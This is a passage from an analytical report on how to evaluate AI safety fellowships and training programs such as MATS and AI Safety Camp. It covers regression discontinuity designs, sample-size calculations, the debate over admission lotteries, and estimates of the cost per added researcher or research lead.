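Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates, which the funder awarded strictly by score. They compared applicants ranked first or second above the funding threshold with those ranked first or second below it. Of those just above, 26 percent later won a larger midcareer grant, compared with 10 percent of those just below. There was no such gap between other neighboring ranks, such as between these winners and the ones ranked just above them, which is good evidence that the grant caused the difference, not ability.

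Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in research money than the near misses, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competition, 28 percent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the near misses. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations. An evaluation that measured leadership by later grants would therefore have found a large effect that did not appear in research output.

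The near misses had also become less willing to compete. Only 40 percent of them applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59 percent of the narrow winners. Among those who applied, 25 percent of the near misses and 44 percent of the winners succeeded. The difference in applying accounts for between 5 and 8 points of the 16-point gap in the share of each group that won the grant, depending on which group's success rate one uses. Rejection by a fellowship program may also discourage applicants. If it does, comparing fellows with rejected applicants overstates the program's benefit, because nobody would have been rejected if the program hadn't existed.

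In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied for US National Institutes of Health grants averaging $1.3 million over five years. Scores largely but not entirely determined who won, so the regression discontinuity design was fuzzy. The study compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses, all within 5 points of the funding line. The two groups did not differ on any of 11 earlier characteristics, including publications and institutional reputation, and the number of scores around the line showed no sign of manipulation.

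A near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the agency's records over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But among scientists who stayed, 16.1 percent of the near misses' papers in the first five years were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners. To test whether this was only because rejection had driven out weaker researchers, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with few highly cited papers until equal shares of the two groups remained. The near misses still did better. They concluded that failure had probably improved some of the people who persisted.

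*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* describes a later test by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) that used more than 100,000 applications to 14 programs. The researchers also found that rejected applicants who applied again had a higher citation impact than those who did not, but they attributed this mainly to selection, because rejected people are more likely to reapply if their work has gone well in the meantime.

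Evaluators of AI safety fellowships could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a program follows 100 fellows and 100 near misses. Ninety fellows stay in the field and 6 of them become leads, while 60 near misses stay and 5 of them become leads. The near misses have a higher rate of becoming leads if only those who stayed are counted (8.3 percent against 6.7 percent), but the fellows have a higher rate if everyone is counted (6 percent against 5 percent). Only the second comparison keeps the groups as they were on the day of the decision, so the evaluator also has to trace the people who left.

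### Where MATS's cutoffs are

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the last stage, at least one stream ranked 189 of them, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist. MATS's counts of the last stage differ. Its overview gives about 600, and *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* includes 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream.

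The composite was the only score that applied across streams. It decided most admissions to the last stage, but the cutoff was not strict. Among applicants to the empirical track, MATS found that 16 percent of the lowest-scoring fifth reached the last stage, about 30 percent of the next two fifths, 58 percent of the fourth and almost all of the top fifth. Some low scorers advanced by other routes. MATS advanced 133 people because a language model had recommended them for particular streams, and another 14 for their results on a coding test.

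Crossing that cutoff also did little to raise a person's chance of a place. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that, at the last stage, streams almost never rank people with the lowest scores, and suggests rejecting everyone below about the 30th or 40th percentile. Its table contradicts this. Streams ranked 19 percent of the lowest tenth, 7 percent of the second, 30 percent of the third and 2 percent of the fourth, compared with 38 percent of the top tenth. The lowest four tenths contained 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, so a floor at the 40th percentile would have excluded about a quarter of the people mentors wanted. In a separate check, streams ranked none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest scores, but those 14 averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, which suggests that scores were missing, not that the applicants were weak.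 An evaluator would have to resolve these discrepancies before using the composite.

Even with clean data, comparing applicants on either side of the stage-two cutoff would be a very weak test. Streams ranked about 14 percent of people in the lowest 40 percent, and two-thirds of all ranked applicants received offers, so someone just above the cutoff had roughly a 10 percent chance of a place. If MATS raised the share of its fellows working in safety by 20 points, people just above and just below the cutoff would differ by only 2 points. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent takes about 9,800 people in each group, more than four times the total number of applicants.

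The cutoff between an offer and the waitlist matters far more to the applicant, but each stream has its own, because it ranks its own applicants and makes offers until its places run out. An evaluator could measure how many ranks each applicant was from their stream's last offer, much as Bol and colleagues measured distance from the funding threshold. This would be messy because 56 percent of the people who applied to streams applied to six or more, so someone who narrowly misses one stream's cutoff can join another. A person on the waitlist may also get a place when somebody else declines.

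A more basic problem is that mentors know how many places they have. A mentor with two places who ranks one applicant second and another third has deliberately chosen between them, whereas the reviewers in the American study could not control exactly where an applicant fell relative to the funding line. If mentors have any skill at choosing applicants, fellows would have done somewhat better than waitlisted applicants even without MATS, and a simple comparison would overstate its effect. A large gap would therefore be ambiguous, but a gap near zero would suggest that MATS has little effect.

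### How many people a study needs

Evaluators usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, which they call power. To distinguish two shares p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. To detect a difference between 70 and 50 percent in safety work, n is 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90. If 5 percent of fellows and 2 percent of near misses become leads, n is 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. Leadership needs more people because it is rare, even though in this example the program more than doubles it.

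Those figures apply when chance decides who gets in. Regression discontinuity needs more people because admission and score rise together, and the evaluator has to separate their effects. If ρ is the correlation between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²). With a cutoff in the middle, that factor is 2.75 for normally distributed scores (ρ² is about 0.64) and 4 for evenly spread scores (ρ² is 0.75). The World Bank's *Development Impact* blog gives the same two factors and warns that they apply only if the evaluator uses everyone's scores, however far from the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* (Deke and Dragoset, 2012) used data from four education studies and found that the required sample rose to between 9 and 17 times that of a randomized trial, mainly because evaluators discard people whose scores fall outside a window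 around the cutoff.

| People needed in each group | 70% v. 50% in safety work | 5% v. 2% becoming leads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides who gets in | 90 | 585 |
| Regression discontinuity, normally distributed scores | 250 | 1,610 |
| Regression discontinuity, evenly spread scores | 360 | 2,340 |
| Regression discontinuity, narrow window | 810 to 1,540 | 5,270 to 9,950 |

The last row may not carry over exactly from schools to fellowships. A program can get a better figure by entering its own scores into *rdpower*, a free software package for these calculations.

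A simple comparison of MATS's 126 offers with its 63 waitlisted applicants would have a 76 percent chance of detecting the difference in safety work, if everyone accepted their offers and the evaluator traced everyone in both groups. It would have only about a 21 percent chance of detecting the difference in leads, with about six expected among the fellows and one on the waitlist. Six cohorts of the same size would raise that chance to 80 percent. Recruiting them would take two years at three cohorts a year, and the evaluator would then have to wait for people to become leads.

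Speed-up is easier to study because an evaluator can record how many months each person took to find a job, not only whether they found one. If the time to a first safety job has a standard deviation of 10 months, an evaluator needs about 98 people in each group to detect a speed-up of 4 months. But the result depends heavily on what counts as a job. Eighteen months after the admission decision, a fellow who took a 12-month extension may still be in it, while a narrowly rejected applicant who went straight to an employer would have been working for a year. The auditor proposed full-time work on AI safety at 18 months as the main outcome, so the evaluator would have to decide beforehand whether an extension counts.

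### Pooling programs and starting from a prior

Most programs are too small to run such a study alone. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. Rejected applicants are plentiful (MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts about 7,000 applications over five cohorts), but the number of fellows limits what a study can detect. The auditor therefore suggested that programs pool their data, while acknowledging that the combined result would show little about any one program.

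A middle course is to let each program's result count according to how precise it is. If the programs' true effects vary around their average with a standard deviation τ, and one program's estimate has a standard error s, the weight on its own data is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

and the rest goes to the average of all programs. Suppose τ is 10 percentage points. MATS's comparison of 126 people with 63 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so its own data would get 64 percent of the weight. For LASR Labs, with 14 fellows and 14 near misses, the standard error is about 18 points and the weight only 23 percent. A small program could then report something without pretending to know its own effect precisely.

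Pooling also requires shared definitions and a way to match people across programs. Otherwise, an applicant whom MATS rejected and LASR Labs accepted would count as a near miss in one dataset and a fellow in the other. Admission rules differ too. A commenter who had worked on selection at ML4Good said that some programs admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, so their cutoff doesn't depend on how many places they have. The commenter still expected the 15th and 16th candidates to be almost equal.

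In the discussion of the audit, another commenter worried that a small study would find nothing significant and readers would conclude that the program did not work. A third replied that this would be a misreading, because showing that an effect is close to zero needs a different test, and that Bayesian methods can inform decisions with less data. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, an estimate of what seemed likely before the study, and updates it with the results. Suppose the prior is that MATS raises the share in safety work by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the study then finds 12 points with a standard error of 7.5. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 27 points, so the result isn't significant. But a funder can still use the updated estimate of 9.5 points, with a 94 percent chance that the effect is above zero and a 77 percent chance that it exceeds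 5.

For leads, the same method gives an estimate that depends mostly on the evaluator's prior. If the prior is 1 extra lead per 100 fellows, give or take 2, and one cohort shows a difference of 3, the updated estimate is 1.7. The prior gets about 63 percent of the weight, so two funders who started out disagreeing would still disagree.

### The dispute over randomizing

A commenter used to the standards of global health programs wanted MATS to go further and randomize one round, admitting some of its best applicants by lottery and following everyone for three to five years. That would remove the doubts about mentors' skill and the shape of the slope. Beyond the total effect, it would also show which outcomes the program changes, such as whether it helps people get more jobs but not better ones, or keeps them out of work on AI capabilities.

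Kidd replied that this would not be very valuable. He thinks there are probably only a few years until artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), so choosing even slightly worse fellows could do a lot of harm, particularly by wasting the best mentors' time. He also said that mentors are MATS's main clients. They volunteer and want only the strongest people, and MATS can't make them work with anyone else. MATS has described its selection as a "chain of trust" in which advisors select mentors and mentors select fellows. Finally, he objected that the most important results would take a long time to arrive.

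The objection about mentors is strong against a lottery for the whole cohort, but much weaker if the lottery decides only the last place in a stream. A mentor who can't choose between two people for that place could flip a coin and still work only with someone they wanted. Selection scores barely predict how fellows perform once admitted, so the expected loss in quality would be small. If 30 mentors agreed in each cohort, three cohorts would provide the 90 pairs needed to detect a 20-point difference in safety work. Detecting the difference in leads would take about 20 cohorts.

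Short timelines weaken the case for some studies more than others. If three years remain, evidence on jobs that arrives in 18 months could still improve four or five later cohorts, but evidence on research leads that takes five years would come too late to help. Someone who shares Kidd's forecast can therefore reasonably reject a trial that measures leadership and still want one that measures employment.

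Commenters also disagreed about whether a lottery is fair. One thought it harsh to turn away the best applicant at a critical point in their career. Another replied that the ranking among the top candidates is mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance could be fairer, and that the program could give losers a certificate saying they had qualified. Some funders already use lotteries. In the 2025 round of Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Mana Tūāpapa Future Leader Fellowship* in New Zealand, 154 of 194 eligible applications passed the referees' filter and entered a ballot for 20 fellowships. The 134 applicants who lost the ballot could serve as a comparison group, although with only 20 winners a study would be about as precise as one with 35 people in each group.

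The auditor thought urgency was a reason to follow up past applicants instead. Nobody would have to randomize anything or ask a mentor to take an unwanted fellow, and evaluators wouldn't have to wait for outcomes from older cohorts. People who applied to MATS's cohort 6.0 in 2024 have already had more than two years to find work. The auditor expected programs to have the scores on file, and an evaluator could look up most jobs and publications online. Another commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they were doing, which would cost $3,150 for the 63 on MATS's waitlist. Including the 330 people whom streams had considered for a work test or interview but never ranked would cost another $16,500.

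Old scores may be less useful than the auditor hoped, because each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants before cohort 9.0 and there is no common score to compare. A commenter with technical hiring experience had once found that interviewers who used the same labels were judging different things. They proposed checking how much reviewers' scores differed on the same applications before relying on the scores.

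Kidd offered alternatives, including a panel of experts to judge fellows' research at the end of the program and a database of everyone in AI safety that records how they got there. The panel would also need to judge work by people who had not attended, or it would measure quality without showing what MATS added. The database would need to include rejected applicants who left the field, and they are the hardest to find.

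### Whether the cutoff is the right place to look

Several commenters objected that comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants measures a program's effect on the wrong people. The ML4Good commenter said that a course with 15 places exists mainly for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The organizers admit the other 12 partly because they can't be sure who the top three will be. A study at the cutoff would compare the 15th person with the 16th, so it wouldn't measure the effect on the top three.

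The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the most difference to applicants near the cutoff. The auditor accepted that the result applies only to applicants near the cutoff. It can help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but it isn't enough to decide whether the program should exist.

Both positions depend on how much a program improves the work of its best participants, which nobody has measured. Suppose that without the program, the top three participants in a cohort of 15 would produce 60 percent of its total value. Raising the value of their work by 20 percent would then add as much as raising the value of the others' work by 30 percent. Apollo Research partly supports both positions, since Hobbhahn might have led a team without MATS, but probably not Apollo.

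A good program may also have only a small effect at the cutoff. Mentors may design their projects for a typical fellow, and the last person admitted may struggle with work that suits everyone else. If a program admits 15 fellows, comparing the 15th and 16th candidates could then correctly show no benefit to the 15th but miss the benefit to the other fellows.

### Near misses who find another way in

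Some rejected applicants are admitted later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 26 percent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that streams ranked 15 percent of these returning applicants, compared with 6 percent of first-time applicants. If an evaluator drops near misses who later got in, the comparison group loses some of its most persistent members. It is better to keep people in the group set by their first decision and correct for later admissions, as in a fuzzy design.

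Some narrowly rejected applicants join a different fellowship. If MATS raises the share of people working in safety by 20 percentage points, and 40 percent of the rejected group attend a program that is just as good, the measured difference falls to 12 points and the study needs about 2.8 times as many people. The 12-point figure is right for a funder asking what MATS adds to a field that already has LASR Labs and ARENA, but it understates what fellowships achieve in total. Estimating the total requires knowing what happened to applicants who attended no fellowship, who may not be comparable because they lost interest or found something better.

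Fellows and near misses also compete with each other for jobs. Suppose there are 10 junior posts, and without the program each group would get five. If the program helps its fellows win seven, the near misses get three. The comparison shows a difference of four, but the field still has 10 researchers. Even a randomized trial would have this flaw, so a study of hiring needs evidence from employers about whom they would otherwise have hired.

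### Permission, and fixing the analysis in advance

People applied to these programs to get a place, not to take part in a study of their careers. The auditor therefore said that programs should either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document why a legitimate interest justifies using the data without it. If programs use the data without consent, analysts should replace names with codes and report no individual's result. Asking for consent could bias the findings, because if only half of the near misses agree, those who left the field may be missing, as in alumni surveys. For new applicants, a consent checkbox on the application form would solve most of the problem. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database that shares information about participants and job applicants with their consent, which could make it easier to link records across programs.

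Reporting how many applicants became research leads raises a privacy problem that reporting junior jobs doesn't. If one person on a waitlist of 63 went on to found an organization, readers could probably guess who it was from the published total. Pooling several cohorts would help.

A program that holds its own data can also run the analysis privately and publish only a flattering result. One commenter pointed out that MATS could do this in an afternoon by giving its applicant records and the auditor's proposal to an AI model. Another recommended publicly registering the definitions and planned analysis, with a date, before anyone looks at outcomes, and having someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted record each person's career.

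The registered plan for a study of leads would have to define a lead and specify how many years to wait and how wide a window around the funding line to use. It would also need rules for extensions, returning applicants and people nobody can trace. Wang and colleagues reported results for windows of 5, 10 and 25 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the width. Someone outside the program should hold the list of narrowly rejected applicants from the start, so that nobody can quietly drop those who did well.

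## What one more researcher or lead costs: AI Safety Camp and other estimates

Funders need to know what a program cost as well as what it achieved, because a program that adds three leads for $1 million produces more leads per dollar than one that adds four for $10 million. Nearly all published estimates in AI safety give the cost of a new researcher, who may never become a lead. The most detailed outside estimate covers AI Safety Camp.

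### How Arb counted new researchers

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimated how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp. The organizers paid the research firm Arb $10,000 for the work. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp, and Arb invited the organizers to comment before publication. Arb declared these ties, and Holton investigated independently.

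Only about 10 percent of participants answered the survey, so Holton and Yagudin relied mainly on tracing 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. All three camps ran online and had ended long enough ago for participants to have published. Holton and Yagudin looked for people who had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterward, not counting the camp project itself or any follow-on work, and found 21 (20.8 percent). They then removed anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9 percent) whose careers the camp had plausibly redirected.

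The survey gave figures above and below this. Four of the 24 respondents (16.7 percent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate would be 1.6 percent of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable figure and settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

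Eight people out of 101 is a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent. A bigger problem is that the eight might have written their first papers without the camp, since Holton and Yagudin warned that it draws people who are already interested in AI safety. Excluding people with earlier research experience only partly deals with this, because a keen beginner is also likely to publish eventually. It can also leave out experienced researchers whom the camp drew into safety from a related field.

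Rejected applicants would be the natural comparison group, but the camp may have few of them. Leech recalled that it accepted about 80 percent of applicants in 2018.

### From $6,000 to $187,000 per researcher

The cost per new researcher is the camp's budget divided by the number of participants it turns into researchers, which is the number of participants times the conversion rate. The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants. The table uses their budgets and rates, including the lowest rate from the survey.

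| Share who became researchers because of the camp | Cost each, at $60,000 a year | Cost each, at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |

The assessment's headline range, $12,000 to $30,000, comes from pairing the smaller budget with the 5 percent rate and the larger budget with the 10 percent rate. That would make sense if a better-funded camp converted more people, but nobody has tested this. If either rate could apply to either budget, the range would be $6,000 to $60,000.

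The conversion rate also comes from smaller camps than the ones whose costs it is used to estimate. The fourth camp had 32 participants, not counting project leads, and the ninth had 130. Jan Kulveit objected in a comment that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one thing. Holton agreed that the early in-person camps were different, and said he therefore trusted the data from the fourth to sixth camps more.

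To judge whether the camp was cheap, Holton and Yagudin compared it with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals for "upskilling", or learning to do safety research, which averaged $53,000 a year. The camp would compare well even if every such grant created a researcher who would not otherwise have become one. But a four-month grant at that annual rate costs about $18,000, which is within the camp's own range.

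The grant also covers someone's living costs while they learn, and a camp alumnus may still need that support afterward. One former participant left a job, spent four months on the camp project and other training, and then went through MATS and its extension. By January 2024 they had done about a year of independent research and had funding for eight and a half more months. Dividing the camp's budget by the number of people like this gives only the cost of the camp, the first step. Holton and Yagudin accepted that programs at different stages complement each other and are hard to compare.

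They also compared spending about $40,000 to create a researcher with spending about $80,000 to fund an existing one for a year, and tentatively preferred the first. Ryan Kidd of MATS called this a false equivalence, because new researchers need training and mentors, which he thought were scarcer than money.

These are still the camp's public figures. Thomas-Walters, who audited the 17 programs, quoted the assessment's warning about participants who were already interested in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), and added that the camp had never had a grant from a major funder. Holton had wanted to repeat the analysis on the eighth edition, which was much larger and had a single format. The camp has since reached at least its eleventh, and an evaluator could now do that analysis and also look for leads among the original 101.

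### The Center for AI Safety's research-years

Counting researchers treats a brilliant scientist and a mediocre one as equal. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has run several training programs, tried to avoid this by estimating the amount and quality of research that each program causes. Its *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness research studies how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

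A participant's expected total is

research-years = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) k(t) dt,

with t running from 0 to 60 years after the program. The first two terms are fixed. The value of the person's type of job relative to a scientist's is s, and their ability relative to the average in machine learning is a. The others can change each year:

- h is the share of a full working year spent on research.
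- r is the topic's relevance, with adversarial robustness as 1.
- p is productivity compared with the person's peak.
- d is the discount for later research, which loses 20 percent of its value each year.
- k is the probability that the person still works in AI.

The Center estimated the total with and without the program, took the difference, and divided it by the cost in millions of dollars.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a $65,000 competition at a machine learning conference, shows how the Center made its estimate. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone has planted in an AI model. The Center first assumed that the competition made each of roughly 200 contestants 1 percentage point more likely to spend a 60-year career on relevant research. That comes to 0.6 research-years per contestant, or 120 in total.

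The Center then adjusted for jobs, counting a professor as 10 scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. Many contestants were engineers, so the total fell to 45. Next it adjusted for relevance, rating trojan research at 10. It assumed that contestants other than engineers already did half their work on trojans and half on topics rated 0.1, for an average of 5.05. If the competition moved 2 percent of their later research to trojans, the average would rise to about 5.15. This gain of 0.1 is ten times the 0.01 in the first step, and the total rose to 360.

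Finally, the Center adjusted for people's productivity and the chance that they leave AI, and discounted later research. This cut the total to 26 research-years, or 390 per $1 million.

### Why a party scored 74 times higher than a competition

By the same method, a social event at a machine learning conference produced 150 research-years for $5,200, or 29,000 per $1 million. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that the student programs produced far fewer research-years per dollar.

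| Program | Cost | Research-years | Cost per research-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | $34 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | $300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | $2,600 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,100 |
| ML Safety Scholars summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | $53,000 |
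| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | $213,000 |

Two inputs explain most of the gap between the social and the competition. The social cost about $15 per attendee, compared with $300 per contestant, and more of the attendees were professors. The Center assumed that the event slightly raised the relevance of their research for years afterward. That is nearly half a research-year for each person who stayed more than about five minutes. A commenter who examined the code found this surprising and asked where the number came from.

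The 29,000 figure also wouldn't hold for $1 million of spending, because only so many people at a conference will attend a social. The Center's curves show that the event scales much less well than a workshop or a prize. The Center warned readers not to conclude that the programs with lower scores weren't worth running.

Other commenters questioned the baselines. The Center compared its programs with paying a talented scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year, which it valued at 84 research-years, and paying a doctoral student $250,000 over five years, which it valued at 8.7. One reader could not see how one person's year could be worth 84. A member of the modeling team explained that the model treated the scientist as 10 times as able as average and the topic as 10 times as relevant, which gives 100 research-years before small deductions for time and productivity. The student had the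 same multipliers but counted as a tenth of a scientist, would work at about half of peak productivity, and would do most of the work later.

Another reader checked the published code for the tenfold ability factor and found that every ability setting was 1. Without that factor, the scientist's year would be worth 8.4 research-years, and the baseline would fall from 170 per $1 million to 17, below the ML Safety Scholars course's 19.

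The Center took its inputs from its staff and from surveys of people who ran such programs, and called them "first-pass guesses". It admitted that plausible disagreements about relevance alone could change a result a thousandfold. To improve the estimates, it recommended comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group. People who disagree can still use the model to find out which input they disagree about.

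In the comments on the Arb assessment, Holton tried converting its figures into research-years. If a new researcher does 10 adjusted years of work and costs $30,000, the camp yields 333 research-years per $1 million. Joel Becker pointed out that with a 20 percent discount rate, even an infinite career adds up to only five years of present value, and that engineers should count for much less than scientists. Holton revised his figure to about 75 and noted that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it again. Together, these changes in assumptions cut the estimate by nearly 90 percent, without any new information about the camp.

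### What a place costs

The cost of a place is easier to establish. An ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average, mostly for staff, and takes around 20 people, so a place costs about €1,500. If the bootcamp changed the career of one participant in 20, each change would cost €30,000.

MATS is far more expensive. The stipend for its January 2027 cohort is about $18,000 for 12 weeks, and a technical fellow can also use up to $44,000 of computing. Housing, offices, research managers and the extension are extra. In an older comment on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, someone writing for MATS said that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which implies $20,000 to $25,000.

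The survey asked people with experience in AI alignment how they valued different achievements. The median of 50 usable answers was $125,000 for one extra technical alignment researcher from a program like MATS, though the answers varied widely. This seems to make expanding MATS a bargain, but one commenter objected that respondents had valued a typical graduate, while the next person admitted would be weaker. The commenter added that others had already paid for much of a fellow's preparation. The MATS commenter replied that mentors use such different criteria that applicants don't form a single ranking, and that an extra place often lets MATS support a mentor it would otherwise have turned away.

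Future Academy, the fellowship that spent $11,000 per fellow, also published a cost of about $10,000 per "counterfactual" career contribution. Its organizers estimated how much a fellow's expected contribution had risen, then multiplied the rise by the share they credited to the program. A rise from 2 to 10, with 10 percent credited to the program, scores 0.8. The result depends heavily on the share the organizers chose. Crediting 20 percent instead would have doubled the score and halved the cost per unit.

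### Cost per added lead

None of these figures gives the cost of a lead. The calculation is

cost per added lead = total cost / (leads observed − leads expected anyway).

Suppose a hypothetical program trains 100 fellows at $50,000 each, and 8 of them are leads five years later. The program cost $5 million, or $625,000 per lead. If 5 of the 8 would have been leads by then without the program, it added only 3, at about $1.67 million each.

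The number of leads expected without the program matters most and is the hardest to know. If it is 7 instead of 5, the cost per added lead rises to $5 million. If it is 8, the program added no leads and the cost per added lead has no finite value. Suppose the estimate of 5 came from following 100 similar people who did not attend. The 95 percent interval for the difference of 3 leads would then run from about −4 to 10, so the cost per added lead could be as low as about $500,000, with no upper limit.

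An evaluator should therefore report added leads per $1 million, which still makes sense when it is zero or negative. In the example it is 0.6, with an interval from about −0.8 to 2. Reporting it this way also avoids the mistake of averaging costs per lead. If it is equally likely that 3 or 7 fellows would have led anyway, the cost per added lead is either $1 million or $5 million, which average $3 million. But the program adds an average of 3 leads for its $5 million, so a funder who supports many such programs would pay $1.67 million per added lead.

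Subtracting the people who would have worked on AI safety anyway matters as much in real programs. BlueDot Impact estimates that its 2022 course brought in only about 20 of the 123 alumni it later found working on AI safety. Dividing the course's cost by 123 instead of 20 would make the cost per person look about a sixth as high.

### What moves the figure

The table changes one thing at a time in the invented example.

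| What the evaluator does | Leads observed | Expected anyway | Cost counted | Cost per added lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every lead as added | 8 | 0 | $5 million | $625,000 |
| Subtracts those who would have led anyway | 8 | 5 | $5 million | $1.67 million |
| Counts anyone who supervises a researcher | 15 | 10 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Counts only people whose agenda others use | 2 | 1 | $5 million | $5 million |
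| Waits eight years instead of five | 10 | 9 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Adds another program's spending on the same fellows | 8 | 5 | $6 million | $2 million |
| Adds mentors' time at $150 an hour | 8 | 5 | $5.75 million | $1.92 million |
| Deducts the value of the fellows' research | 8 | 5 | $3.15 million | $1.05 million |

A looser definition of a lead usually, but not always, lowers a program's estimated cost per additional lead. It raises both the number of leads observed and the number expected without the program, and the estimate falls only if the difference between them grows.

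The estimated cost per added lead depends on when the evaluation happens, because the program makes some people leads sooner than they would have been otherwise. An evaluation after two years would probably find no added leads, so the program can look worthless. A later evaluation that finds three can make it look fairly cheap. By year eight, two of those three would have become leads without the program, which leaves one and can make the program look expensive.

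If the three added leads also needed an introductory course, the simplest correction is to add what that course spent on all 100 fellows, which is $1 million in this example. An evaluator who adds the two programs' costs together and also divides the credit between them would correct for the course twice.

Mentors at MATS are volunteers, so its budget leaves out the cost of their time. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a cohort of 100 fellows would have about 83. If each mentor spent five hours a week for 12 weeks, they would give about 5,000 hours in total, or two and a half working years. Holton and Yagudin put the base salary of technical staff at private organizations at $200,000 to $300,000, or up to $150 an hour, and pay including equity at OpenAI or Anthropic at up to $1 million, or $500 an hour. At $500 an hour, mentors' time would add $2.5 million to the cost of the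 cohort, bringing the cost of each added lead to $2.5 million.

Even that might be too little if good mentors are as scarce as Kidd believes, since their salaries wouldn't reflect the value of the research they gave up. But Kidd also said that fellows boost their mentors' research, and that several mentors credit MATS with helping them develop as research leads. Some of the leads a program adds may therefore be mentors, whom a count of fellows would leave out.

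Fellows also produce research during the program. Kidd guessed that the median MATS fellow had slightly more research impact than the median 2022 Long-Term Future Fund grantee. If fellows' work is worth what the fund pays an independent researcher, about $80,000 a year, 100 fellows produce about $1.85 million of research in 12 weeks. A funder who wanted that research anyway should deduct its value from the program's cost before calculating the cost per lead, but one who thinks most beginners' projects are worth little should deduct almost nothing.

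These estimates are all averages, but a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places needs to know what those ten would cost. Each might cost $25,000, because the program already has its staff and offices. If the new fellows are as likely as the others to become added leads, the ten places would produce 0.3 of an added lead for $250,000, or $833,000 per added lead. If they are half as likely, the cost returns to $1.67 million per added lead.

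### Why a cost per researcher doesn't give a cost per lead

The cost of a new lead includes some of the money spent on researchers after they enter the field. If a program spends $30,000 per new researcher and one in 10 becomes a lead, it spends $300,000 per lead. But if each of the 10 also needs three years of grants at $80,000 a year before one of them is ready to lead, the field spends another $2.4 million. Only part of that belongs in the cost of the lead, because the grants also pay for research. Mentors' time may limit the number of leads more than money does, in which case 10 more junior researchers competing for the same supervisors might produce no additional lead.

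The two estimates also concern different people. To find researchers who needed the camp, Holton and Yagudin excluded anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Many future leads have that experience. A program can turn an existing researcher into a lead without adding to the count of researchers. Marius Hobbhahn, who had published safety research before MATS, would be an example if MATS made him a lead. A program made up entirely of existing researchers could add several leads but no new researchers, so its cost per new researcher would be infinite.

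The camp's participants work under "research leads", who propose and run the projects. The assessment also left these leads out of the 100 participants it counted, and it assumed that established researchers gained nothing. Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, said the camp sets a lower bar for research leads than MATS does for mentors, so some leads learn the job by doing it. Kidd said that several MATS alumni credit the camp with helping them develop as research leads, and that leaving this out was a mistake. Holton agreed that including it would be a valuable follow-up.

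The assessment's closest thing to a count of leads is the organizers' list of positions that alumni had taken. It includes at least 13 founders, about 5 percent of the 249 participants, with two at Apollo Research and two at Arb itself. At the camp's budget, a founder would seem to cost between $11,000 and $57,000, about the same as a new researcher. The figure is this low because it credits the camp with every founder, with no deduction for those who also attended other programs or might have founded something anyway.

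### Valuing a speed-up

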